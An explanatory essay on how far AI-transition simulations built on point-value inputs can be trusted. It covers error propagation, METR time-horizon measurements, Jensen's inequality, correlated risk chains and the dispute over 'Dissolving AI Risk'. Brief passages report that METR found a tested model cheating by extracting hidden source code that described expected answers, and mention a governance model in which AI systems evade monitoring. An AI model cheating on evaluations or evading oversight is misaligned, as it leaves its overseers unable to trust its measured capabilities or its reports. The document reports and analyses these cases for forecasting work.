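# Can a simulation of the AI transition guide strategy when its inputs are single numbers?

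## What does a simulation of the AI transition compute, and what does a single number leave out?

The AI transition is the passage from today's artificial intelligence to systems that can do nearly all the intellectual work people now do, and possibly on to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Governments, AI companies and research institutes already have to choose whether to race or agree to pause, whether to launch a system early or hold it back, and how much to spend on safety research. They have no earlier transition to learn from, so some planners use simulations, which are simplified mathematical models, usually run on a computer, that convert a set of assumptions into a result for each strategy. The result is most often the probability that things turn out well if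 the planner follows that strategy.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns an agreement between rival powers to restrain AI development, gives a typical list of inputs. One is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides. Another is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first wins the race. A further input is how much a state values winning compared with keeping the agreement, which no study of AI systems could supply because it is a preference.

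A simulation's output depends on its purpose. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic side of the transition, produces paths over time for economic growth, consumption, investment and the share of work that AI automates. Models built to compare strategies reduce such paths to a score for each strategy, then rank the strategies by score.

A simulation's structure and parameters together produce its result. The structure is the equations, actors and events in the model. In GATE, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested. A parameter is an input that the modeller sets before a run, such as the cost of expanding the stock of machinery quickly. Users can change many of GATE's parameters without changing its structure.

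Whether a simulation computes a quantity or takes it as a fixed input depends partly on how much the modeller tried to explain. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* tracks whether the AI systems that help build later AI systems stay cooperative with human oversight. The research group concedes that most of its parameters result from processes it does not model. It estimates these parameters and holds them constant.

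### The delay model

The delay model, a small worked example, has the same structure. Its inputs are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of real risks, so its output is not a forecast.

The question is how many years to wait before launching advanced AI. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but the world stays exposed to other dangers in the meantime, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with heart disease who can postpone a risky operation in the hope of a safer method, and who may die of the disease while waiting. He grants that there may be no single moment of launch, only a gradual spread of more capable systems, and keeps the single launch because it makes the trade-off easier to see. The delay model does the same. After t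 years of waiting, the chance of a good outcome is

G(t) = exp(−h t) × (1 − R exp(−s t))

The first factor, exp(−h t), is the chance of getting through a wait of t years without a catastrophe from some other source, where h is the yearly hazard of waiting. At h = 0.03, the world has about a 97% chance of getting through any one year, and these chances multiply from year to year.

The second factor is the chance that the launch goes well. R, the risk of disaster if the launch happens now, is set at 0.4. The yearly rate of safety progress, s, is 0.2, so each year of work removes about 18% of the remaining launch risk, and the risk halves roughly every three and a half years.

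| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance that the launch goes well | Chance of a good outcome, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 85.3% | 73.4% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 94.6% | 70.1% |

A five-year wait therefore ranks first, a ten-year wait second and an immediate launch last. The first year of waiting adds about five percentage points to G. By the tenth year most of the launch risk has gone, and an extra year lowers G by about one point. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimalist model of the same trade-off, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. In the delay model that happens after about 5.6 years, when G is 73.5%.

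R, s and h are the parameters, and the number of years, t, is the strategy the planner chooses. The rest is structure, which assumes one decision maker who can wait, one launch, a constant hazard and no rival who might launch first. If those assumptions are wrong, better values for R, s and h will not correct them.

### Chance and ignorance

The formula gives G directly. Many simulations are too complicated to solve with a formula, so the modeller has the computer play out one possible history at a time, using random draws to decide whether each event happens. The delay model can also be run this way. In each run of the five-year wait, the computer first draws whether a catastrophe strikes during the wait, with probability 13.9%. If none does, it draws whether the launch fails, with probability 14.7%. Out of 10,000 runs, about 1,390 end badly during the wait, about 1,270 end badly at the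 launch and about 7,340 end well. The share of good endings varies between batches of 10,000 runs. According to the usual formula for sampling error, it falls within 0.9 percentage points of 73.4% in 95 batches out of 100.

The margin in "73.4%, plus or minus 0.9" reflects only random differences between runs, though a reader could easily take it for a measure of how well anyone knows the chance of a good outcome. A million runs would shrink it to 0.09 points without teaching anyone anything about AI. Every run uses the same R, s and h, and differs from the others only in whether an accident happens. The modeller set the likelihood of accidents before the first run.

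Engineers who calculate whether structures will fail call chance aleatory uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, work through a simple case. A structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, both vary at random around those averages, and the structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. With the averages and the amount of variation fixed, the probability of failure is a single number, 0.27%. But engineers have to estimate those inputs from limited knowledge, and when the inputs are uncertain, so is the failure probability. If the average load is 25 instead of 20, the same formula gives about 1.0%, nearly four times as much.

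Li and colleagues also remark, without giving a count, that many authors in structural engineering still confuse chance with ignorance when they analyse reliability. These are specialists with a well-developed theory to draw on, and a planner who sees a simulation only as a chart in a briefing has less protection against the same mistake.

Whether an uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends partly on the modeller. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic, or ignorance, if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory, or chance, otherwise. By that test, a good part of the launch risk in the delay model is ignorance. Whether a particular AI system will behave safely is presumably a fact about how its builders made it, and better tests might reveal that fact before launch. Each run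 of the delay model instead decides the outcome at random, as if by flipping a weighted coin. The hazard h is closer to chance, at least for a planner who cannot foresee wars and pandemics.

A modeller represents ignorance about a parameter by replacing the single number with a distribution, a list of possible values with a probability for each. Suppose a planner considering an immediate launch thinks R is either 0.2 or 0.6, with even odds. The chance of a good outcome is 80% if R is 0.2 and 40% if R is 0.6. The average is 60%, the same figure as in the table. That is still the right figure for a planner who must decide today and cannot learn more. But a planner who could first commission tests to distinguish the two values could then launch only if R is 0.2, so the average is a poor guide for that planner.

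Monte Carlo sampling extends this to distributions with many values and to models with many parameters. The computer runs the model many times, each time drawing parameter values from their distributions, and the analyst collects the results. If the computer draws a new R for every history and then tosses its weighted coin, about 6,000 of 10,000 histories end well, just as they would with R fixed at 0.4, and the tally shows none of the planner's uncertainty about R. To show it, the analyst needs an outer loop that draws a value of R and an inner loop that runs a large batch of histories with that value. About half the batches then show 80% good endings and the other half 40%.

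*Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* discusses a two-stage procedure of this sort for leaks and ruptures. The probability of a leak is a fixed number if chance is the only source of uncertainty, and the bounds around it reflect only the number of simulated cases. When the parameters are also uncertain, that probability is itself a random variable, and the bounds reflect the analyst's ignorance about the parameters.

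The term "Monte Carlo" is ambiguous because it covers any use of random draws, including draws that decide events. If a team reports running 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, readers need to know what varied between runs to tell which uncertainty the spread represents. The EleutherAI model has no random events, so each setting of the parameters gives one curve. At the group's central setting, the uncooperative share of AI labour settles near 25%. The bands around the group's median paths come entirely from varying the parameters. Researchers who examined CovidSim, an epidemic model that informed British policy in 2020, recommended a similar approach, according to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*. They wanted forecasts of deaths to be based on many simulations with slightly different assumptions rather than a single run.

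### What a point value stands for

A point value is a single number that a modeller uses for a parameter whose true value is uncertain. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether it is the most likely value, the median or the mean. Suppose a planner believes that the yearly hazard h is 1% with probability 0.40, 3% with probability 0.35, and 10% with probability 0.25. The most likely value is 1%. The median, the value at which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 3%. The mean, which weights each value by its probability, is about 4%. Each is a reasonable summary of the same beliefs, but the largest is about four times the smallest. Such gaps occur when a distribution is lopsided, as beliefs about a hazard naturally are, because a hazard cannot fall below zero but might be far higher than expected.

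Many point values don't summarise a distribution, because the modeller never wrote one down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rivals that can each race or pause, and assumes that a player that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, though the equations would also work with other values. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values in its own model rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

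Modellers have decent reasons for working this way, and one is speed. The delay model runs in an instant, but a detailed simulation may not, and drawing 1,000 sets of parameters and simulating 10,000 histories for each takes ten million runs.

Another reason is transparency. When each parameter has one value, a critic can see it, object to it, put in a different one and watch what happens to the result. The AI Futures Project defends modelling as such on these grounds, since a model sets out in the open a weighing of considerations that would otherwise go on inside the forecasters' heads, and it invites readers who disagree with its guesses to change them. (It does not stop at single guesses itself; it also runs the model with many different parameter settings.)

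Lack of data is the most common reason for using single numbers, and the most awkward one. EleutherAI lists several parameters that matter to its results, including the relative advantage of evading detection over monitoring, and says that only weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments inform them. A modeller with so little evidence can barely defend one number, let alone a lowest and a highest plausible value and a view of how the probability falls between them. But a point value is also a distribution, one that puts all the probability on a single value. It therefore implies more certainty than a wider distribution does, even if the wider one feels like a claim to knowledge nobody has. Entering only s = 0.2 treats a rate of 0.1 or 0.3 as impossible, which hardly any modeller would defend.

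## How far off can the result be when each input is a single number?

If the true rate of safety progress in the delay model is half or twice the 0.2 that the modeller entered, how far off the result is depends on the equations, because some shrink an input error and others enlarge it many times over.

### Inputs that a model multiplies

A modeller might estimate a year's progress on safety by multiplying the number of researchers, the output of each, the speed-up they get from AI tools, and the share of their results that still apply to the next generation of systems. Suppose each of these four inputs is either twice its true value or half of it, with even odds and independently of the other three. There are then 16 equally likely combinations. In six of them, two inputs are too high and two are too low, so the product is right. In eight, three inputs are wrong in one direction and one in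 the other, so the product is off by a factor of four. In the remaining two, all four inputs are too high or all four are too low, so the product is off by a factor of 16.

Real errors come in all sizes, but the same reasoning works if one counts them in doublings, so that an input at twice its true value has an error of +1 and an input at half its true value has an error of −1. Multiplying the inputs adds these errors. The variances of independent errors also add, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If each of n inputs is typically off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of

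2^√n

If a simulation multiplies n inputs, each typically off by a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of 2^√n, which is 4 for four inputs and 8 for nine. "Typically" means that the error stays within the stated factor about two times in three, provided the errors follow a bell curve when counted in doublings. If every input is off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 2^n, which is 16 for four inputs and 512 for nine.

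A modeller can also use the rule to work out how accurate each input must be. For a product of four equally uncertain inputs to be accurate to within a factor of two, each input can be off by only half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4.

The square-root rule applies only when the errors are independent, but one person's errors often share a cause. Someone who is too hopeful about AI safety will probably set several of the four inputs too high. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error in the product is a factor of about nine instead of four.

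The least accurate input adds the most error. If one input is typically off by a factor of eight and the other three by a factor of two, the product of all four is typically off by a factor of about 11. Knowing the worst input exactly would reduce that to 3.3, while knowing the other three exactly would reduce it only to 8.

Adding inputs is much safer than multiplying them. If every term in a sum is positive and within a factor of two of its true value, so is the total.

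### Inputs in an exponent

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. Over three years, a quantity with a doubling time of four months grows 512-fold (nine doublings), while one with a doubling time of seven months grows about 35-fold (just over five doublings). A 1.75-fold difference in doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of more than 14.

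Smaller errors also matter. If a modeller uses a doubling time of four months and the true figure is 10% shorter or longer, the true growth over three years is 1,024-fold or 290-fold instead of 512-fold. A 10% error in the input therefore changes the result by roughly a factor of two. The error grows with the length of the forecast. Over a single year, doubling times of four and seven months give 8-fold and 3.3-fold growth, a much smaller gap than over three years.

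The size of the error also depends on what the modeller asks. If the doubling time stays constant, 512-fold growth takes three years at the faster pace and five and a quarter at the slower one, so the estimated time is off only by the same factor of 1.75 as the doubling time. If progress itself speeds up, dates also become very sensitive to the inputs. The blogger thezvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift events dramatically.

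### What a factor of two means for a probability

A factor-of-two error in a probability of 60% applies to its odds, because the probability itself cannot double. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Doubling them gives 3, a probability of 75%, and halving them gives 0.75, a probability of about 43%. A result of 60% that is accurate to within a factor of two on the odds could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 75%.

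Odds and probabilities are nearly the same when they are small, so doubling the odds of a 1% risk raises it to about 2%. Near certainty, doubling or halving the odds changes the probability very little, from 95% to 97.4% or 90.5%. But the remaining risk roughly halves or doubles, from 5% to 2.6% or 9.5%, which matters to a planner worried about catastrophe.

In the delay model, a five-year wait had a 73.4% chance of a good outcome. The table shows how that figure changes when one input at a time is off by a factor of two. R is a probability, so its odds are halved or doubled.

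| Input | Result with the input halved | Result with the input doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk now, R (25% or 57% instead of 40%) | 78.2% | 68.0% |
| Yearly rate of safety progress, s (0.1 or 0.4 instead of 0.2) | 65.2% | 81.4% |
| Yearly hazard of waiting, h (0.015 or 0.06 instead of 0.03) | 79.1% | 63.2% |

Each error changes the odds of a good outcome by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, because each input affects only part of what can go wrong. If the three errors are independent, they combine by the square-root rule to give a typical range of about 59% to 84%, which is a change in the odds of slightly less than a factor of two in either direction. The result is 48% if all three inputs err in the harmful direction and 90% if all three err in the helpful direction.

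So a model with three inputs, each accurate to within a factor of two, can also be accurate to within a factor of two, whereas a plain product of three such inputs would be off by a factor of 3.3. The short five-year wait helps limit the error. Doubling h lowers the result by 10 percentage points for a five-year wait and by 18 for a ten-year wait, because h is in an exponent and acts for twice as long.

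### How well METR measures time horizons

All of this takes "a factor of two" as given. Researchers have put more effort into measuring the time horizon than most other inputs to AI forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same software tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

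In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that the error bars have historically been "a factor of ~2 in each direction" and are wider for recent systems. He gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 2.7 downwards and 4.2 upwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the intervals get very wide because the suite has few very long tasks and the best systems now solve most of the tasks in it.

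These are 95% intervals, a stricter standard than "two times in three". An input whose 95% interval is a factor of two each way is typically off by a factor of only about 1.4. Each of four inputs needs to be about that accurate for their product to be good to a factor of two. METR's older measurements just meet this requirement, and its recent ones do not.

The choice of analysis can also change a horizon by a factor of two. A March analysis by METR (2026) began with an estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for noise in the human times instead gave 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR calls that correction very uncertain, and making both changes gave 5 hours 20 minutes. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the estimates for recent systems. The results generally stayed within the published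 intervals, but errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

The human times illustrate the difference between independent and shared errors. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, and it estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Averaging four independent timings halves that error, measured in doublings. Averaging does not remove an error common to all the timings, such as one caused by hiring people who are slower than the experts who would normally do the work. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the effects of both kinds of error in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.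 ErnestScribbler discloses that AI wrote practically all the code, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Later systems have been harder still to measure. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the notice is still in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI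 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That helps with the shortage of long tasks, but few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them, so METR may have to guess how long people would take.

Even a perfectly measured horizon might be the wrong input, because a model of AI research needs a measure of what AI systems can do in a company's real work, and a benchmark is only a proxy for that. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons at 80% success. Inside Google, AI systems reach that rate on tasks of about nine minutes, and inside OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam's own upward adjustment. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark results to current systems are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the area may be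 up to ten times faster. But a modeller who multiplied the benchmark figure with other inputs as if it described real work could be off by five doublings from that figure alone, and errors of a factor of two in the other inputs would hardly matter.

### The spread of doubling times

Kwa argues that the trend is much better known than any single horizon. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three at any point barely changes the slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Yet published doubling times differ by far more than 10%. ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, both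 since 2019 and since 2024.

| Source and period | Doubling time | Growth over three years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 35-fold |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | about 185 days | 60-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 up to August | about 135 days | 280-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 5,000-fold |

The longest doubling time is 2.4 times the shortest, but the resulting three-year growth figures differ by a factor of more than 140. METR rounds its 196-day doubling time to seven months, and a modeller who uses the rounded figure gets about a quarter less growth over three years.

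Most of this spread arises because the figures cover different periods and progress seems to have sped up, not because of measurement noise. Anyone who extends the trend, as the AI Futures Project does, has to decide which period is the best guide to the coming years, and more precise measurement of past systems will not settle that. A modeller who enters "four months" with only METR's statistical error leaves out this larger uncertainty.

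The speed-up in AI R&D is now itself an input. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That is a factor of about 1.5 each way, which is good for this field. But errors in a growth rate compound. A quantity that would have grown 35-fold in three years grows about 1,250-fold at twice the rate, and about 100-fold or 44,000-fold at the ends of the interval. Outsiders can do little to narrow the interval, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

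### What would justify a claim of "good to a factor of two"

A modeller who makes this claim should say what the factor applies to (odds, a date or a quantity) and how often the truth should fall inside it. The modeller can then defend the claim by adding up the input errors, as in the delay model, taking into account how far off each input is likely to be, how strongly the result responds to it, and which errors share a cause.

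That defence is weakest for inputs that somebody guessed. For some tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length before anyone had timed it. About 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of nearly three. A product of four independent guesses of that quality would typically be off by a factor of about eight. The researchers were also estimating software tasks, a kind of work they know well. Nobody has been able to check guesses about the rate of safety progress in the same way, and they are unlikely to be better.

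A modeller's claim to be accurate within a factor of two could also rest on a track record. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours, a factor of about 1.6 each way. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she already considered the forecast much too conservative. One miss proves little, but a few dozen such forecasts would show whether results fall within a factor of two as often as the modeller claims. A modeller can collect this record for intermediate outputs like time horizons and dates, but not for the final probability of a good outcome, because there will be only one transition to compare it with.

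## Does putting in the average value give the average result?

A modeller can enter the correct average for every parameter and still get the wrong average result. Suppose a planner who uses the delay model thinks the yearly rate of safety progress, s, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The average is 0.2, and at that value a five-year wait has a 73.4% chance of a good outcome. But the chance is 65.2% if s is 0.1 and 78.4% if s is 0.3. Those two results average 71.8%, which is the probability the planner should give to a good outcome.

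The figure is lower because slow progress raises the launch risk more than fast progress reduces it. Lowering s from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 9.5 percentage points to the risk after five years, while raising it to 0.3 removes only 5.8, because there is less risk left to remove.

### Jensen's inequality

The general rule is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. Draw a graph of a model's result against one uncertain input. If the graph bends downwards, like the top of a hill, the average result is no higher than the result at the average input. If it bends upwards, like a bowl, the average result is no lower. In symbols, X is the uncertain input, f(X) is the result, and E means the average over the distribution:

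E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]) if f bends downwards (a concave function)

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) if f bends upwards (a convex function)

If the graph is a straight line, the average result equals the result at the average value, whatever the distribution. The delay model contains all three cases. The table gives each parameter in turn two equally likely values that average to the original point value, so the result at the average value is 73.4% in every row.

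| Uncertain parameter | Results of a five-year wait | Average result | Shape of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch risk now, R: 0.2 or 0.6 | 79.7% or 67.1% | 73.4% | straight |
| Rate of safety progress, s: 0.1 or 0.3 | 65.2% or 78.4% | 71.8% | bends downwards |
| Yearly hazard of waiting, h: 0.01 or 0.05 | 81.1% or 66.4% | 73.8% | bends upwards |

Uncertainty about the hazard h raises the average, because lowering h from 0.03 to 0.01 adds 9.1 percentage points to the chance of surviving the five years, while raising it to 0.05 subtracts only 8.2. Leaving out uncertainty can therefore make a modeller's result too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the parameter.

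A standard approximation gives the size of the gap:

E[f(X)] − f(E[X]) ≈ ½ × f″(E[X]) × Var(X)

Here f″ measures how sharply the graph bends, and Var(X) is the variance, the average squared distance of X from its mean. Because the distance is squared, doubling the spread roughly quadruples the gap. Changing the two possible values of s from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0 and 0.4 lowers the average result to 66.5% and increases its gap below the result at the average s from 1.6 points to 6.9.

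With moderate spreads, then, the delay model loses little accuracy by using averages. The gap of 1.6 points for s is much smaller than the error of about eight points from entering half or twice the true value. Models of growth are far more nonlinear. The doubling times of four and seven months compared earlier give 512-fold and 35-fold growth over three years. If a modeller thinks the two equally likely, the average growth is 274-fold, but the average doubling time of five and a half months gives only 93-fold growth, about a third as much.

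The same modeller could have averaged speeds instead of times. Doubling times of four and seven months are speeds of 3 and 1.7 doublings a year. These average about 2.4, which gives roughly 135-fold growth over three years. Both 93 and 135 come from "the average value" of the same belief, so the phrase has no definite meaning until the modeller chooses a unit.

### Independent and linked steps

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps that must happen in turn for a catastrophe to occur. A product is linear in each factor when the others are fixed, so multiplying the mean probabilities gives the correct mean for the overall risk if the modeller's uncertainties about the steps are independent of each other.

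Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the modeller thinks each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chance. If the two uncertainties are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, with products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. They average 25%, exactly what the modeller gets by multiplying the two means of 50%. But if the steps move together, so that both probabilities are 10% or both are 90%, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the average is 41%. The general formula is

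E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when the two factors tend to be high together. In this example it is 0.16, the difference between 41% and 25%. If one step were likely exactly when the other was unlikely, the covariance would be −0.16 and the average would be 9%.

Longer chains are more sensitive to whether their steps move together. Six steps of this kind give an average of 1.6% if they are independent and 26.6% if they move together, which is 17 times as much, even though each step on its own is unchanged.

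Steps in a chain about AI often share a cause. Very capable early systems, for example, might be both harder to make safe and harder to contain. Grossi (2025) comments on a model of AI risk built from successive layers in *What are the odds?*. He argues that if we have no reason to prefer one estimate to another, the relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears.

A modeller can get the right answer with single numbers by estimating how likely the second step is if the first has happened. In the example, the first step is nine times as likely in the world where both probabilities are 90% as in the other world. If it happens, we are therefore more likely to be in the 90% world, and the probability of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. Multiplying 50% by 82% gives 41%. Most chain models define each step as conditional on the earlier ones, but these conditional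 probabilities are difficult to estimate because people have to imagine that each earlier step has happened and revise everything else they believe to fit.

### The Fermi paradox

The average can also be the wrong quantity for the question, even when it is correct. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen a sign of other civilisations. People who discuss this puzzle often use the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most published estimates of N exceed 100, which makes an apparently empty sky very surprising.

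In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) trace the surprise to using a single number for each factor. They begin with a made-up case in which nine independent factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The average of each is 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

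The expected number of stars with intelligent life is 100 in both calculations, because the factors are independent and their means multiply. But the chance of finding none differs. That chance is roughly exp(−N), which is close to 1 when N is far below 1 and practically zero when N is 100 or more. Nearly all the empty galaxies therefore come from draws with a very low N. N is below about nine in half of the draws, and draws with an N in the thousands bring the average up to 100 but cannot offset the empty galaxies.

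"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" replaces all seven factors of the Drake equation with distributions. Some are fairly narrow, such as 0.1 to 1 for the fraction of stars with planets. The lifetime of a detectable civilisation ranges from 100 years to 10 billion. The distribution for the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet is by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. A reader who saw only the mean would expect a crowded galaxy, although the same calculation gives a 52% chance that N is below 1, which would mean an empty one.

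The 52% depends on judgement, since nobody has measured the range for the origin of life. As a check, Sandberg and colleagues built a second set of distributions from earlier researchers' published values for each factor. With these, N had a mean of 53 million, a median of 100 and about a 30% probability of being below 1. They also treated the factors as independent. They tested two possible links between them, the spread of life between planets and radiation bursts that sterilise many planets at once, and found only modest effects.

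### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI Risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Froolow, who has a background in health economics, applied the method to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% once advanced AI exists. The essay is now mainly of historical interest because its data are opinions from 2022.

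Froolow took a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and asked readers of online forums for the probability of each. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The average answers ranged from 97.2%, for strong incentives to build such systems, to 57.0%, for the AI's power growing until it disempowers nearly everyone. Multiplying the six averages gave a risk of 18.7%.

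Froolow then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and the headline estimate fell to 1.6%. According to the essay, the estimate fell because one very low answer brings the whole product down, and no high answer can make up for it, since a probability cannot exceed 100%.

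That explains why a typical world in the simulation is safer than the average one, but it gives no reason for the average itself to fall. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, converted back into a probability. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so very low values pull it down strongly. Other ways of summarizing the same survey give very different figures.

| Summary of the survey answers | Risk |
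|---|---|
| Average each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

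With mixed answers, the ordinary mean is 9.7%. Multiplying the ordinary mean of each step also gives about 9.7%, as it should for independent steps. So sampling from the answers did not change the result when the same kind of average is used throughout. The two headline figures, 18.7% and 1.6%, differ because they average different things in different ways.

The gap between 17.3% and 9.7% comes mostly from correlated answers and partly from missing ones. People who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others, and mixing answers from different people removed that correlation. Froolow warns that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Whether to keep the correlation is a matter of judgement. It may only reflect each person's temperament, but it may also reflect a coherent view of how the steps are related, and mixing produces combinations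 of beliefs that nobody in the survey held.

Critics of the headline replied that a decision-maker needs the ordinary mean. Suppose a fund thinks the risk is either 1% or 50%, with equal chance. The mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. In 1,000 independent cases like this one, about 255 would end in catastrophe. A fund that used the 9% figure would turn down full protection priced at 15% of the loss, even though it would save money on average. Likewise, in the essay's own results, about 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%.

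The essay presents the 5,000 products as worlds we might be living in, and the rules of probability require the ordinary mean for a set of possible worlds. The geometric mean can be reasonable for combining several people's forecasts of one event, because it is sensitive to the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which hardly affects the ordinary mean.

Froolow grants that 1.6% may not give fair betting odds, but puts more weight on the spread. Froolow points out that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, and that a shop that ordered trousers to fit that average would sell none. By the same reasoning, a funder should prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, and pay to find out which world it is in.

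This advice is sound for a planner who can learn more before committing, but the survey is a weak basis for it. The survey asked each person for a single probability, and an answer of 50% can mean two things. One person may think the outcome will stay uncertain however much anyone learns, while another may be sure that the problem is either easy or hopeless but not know which. Research could help only the second person choose a strategy, yet both would answer 50%. The comparison with the Fermi paradox also fails. Point values gave the wrong probability of an empty galaxy because that probability is a curved function of N. In the survey, the quantity is already the probability of the event, so its mean is the correct probability.

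### Mean and median growth

The mean and the median of a quantity such as economic output can both be useful, but for different questions. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only assists human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace them and multiply as computing power grows. Sytsma simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 with 1,000 sets of parameter values. The values ranged widely, with the number of full-time AI workers that a unit of computing hardware can support varying by a factor of 1,000.

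Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. A long tail of runs with explosive growth pulled up the mean, so more than half of the runs fell below it. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster because the AI workers were inefficient and short of computing power.

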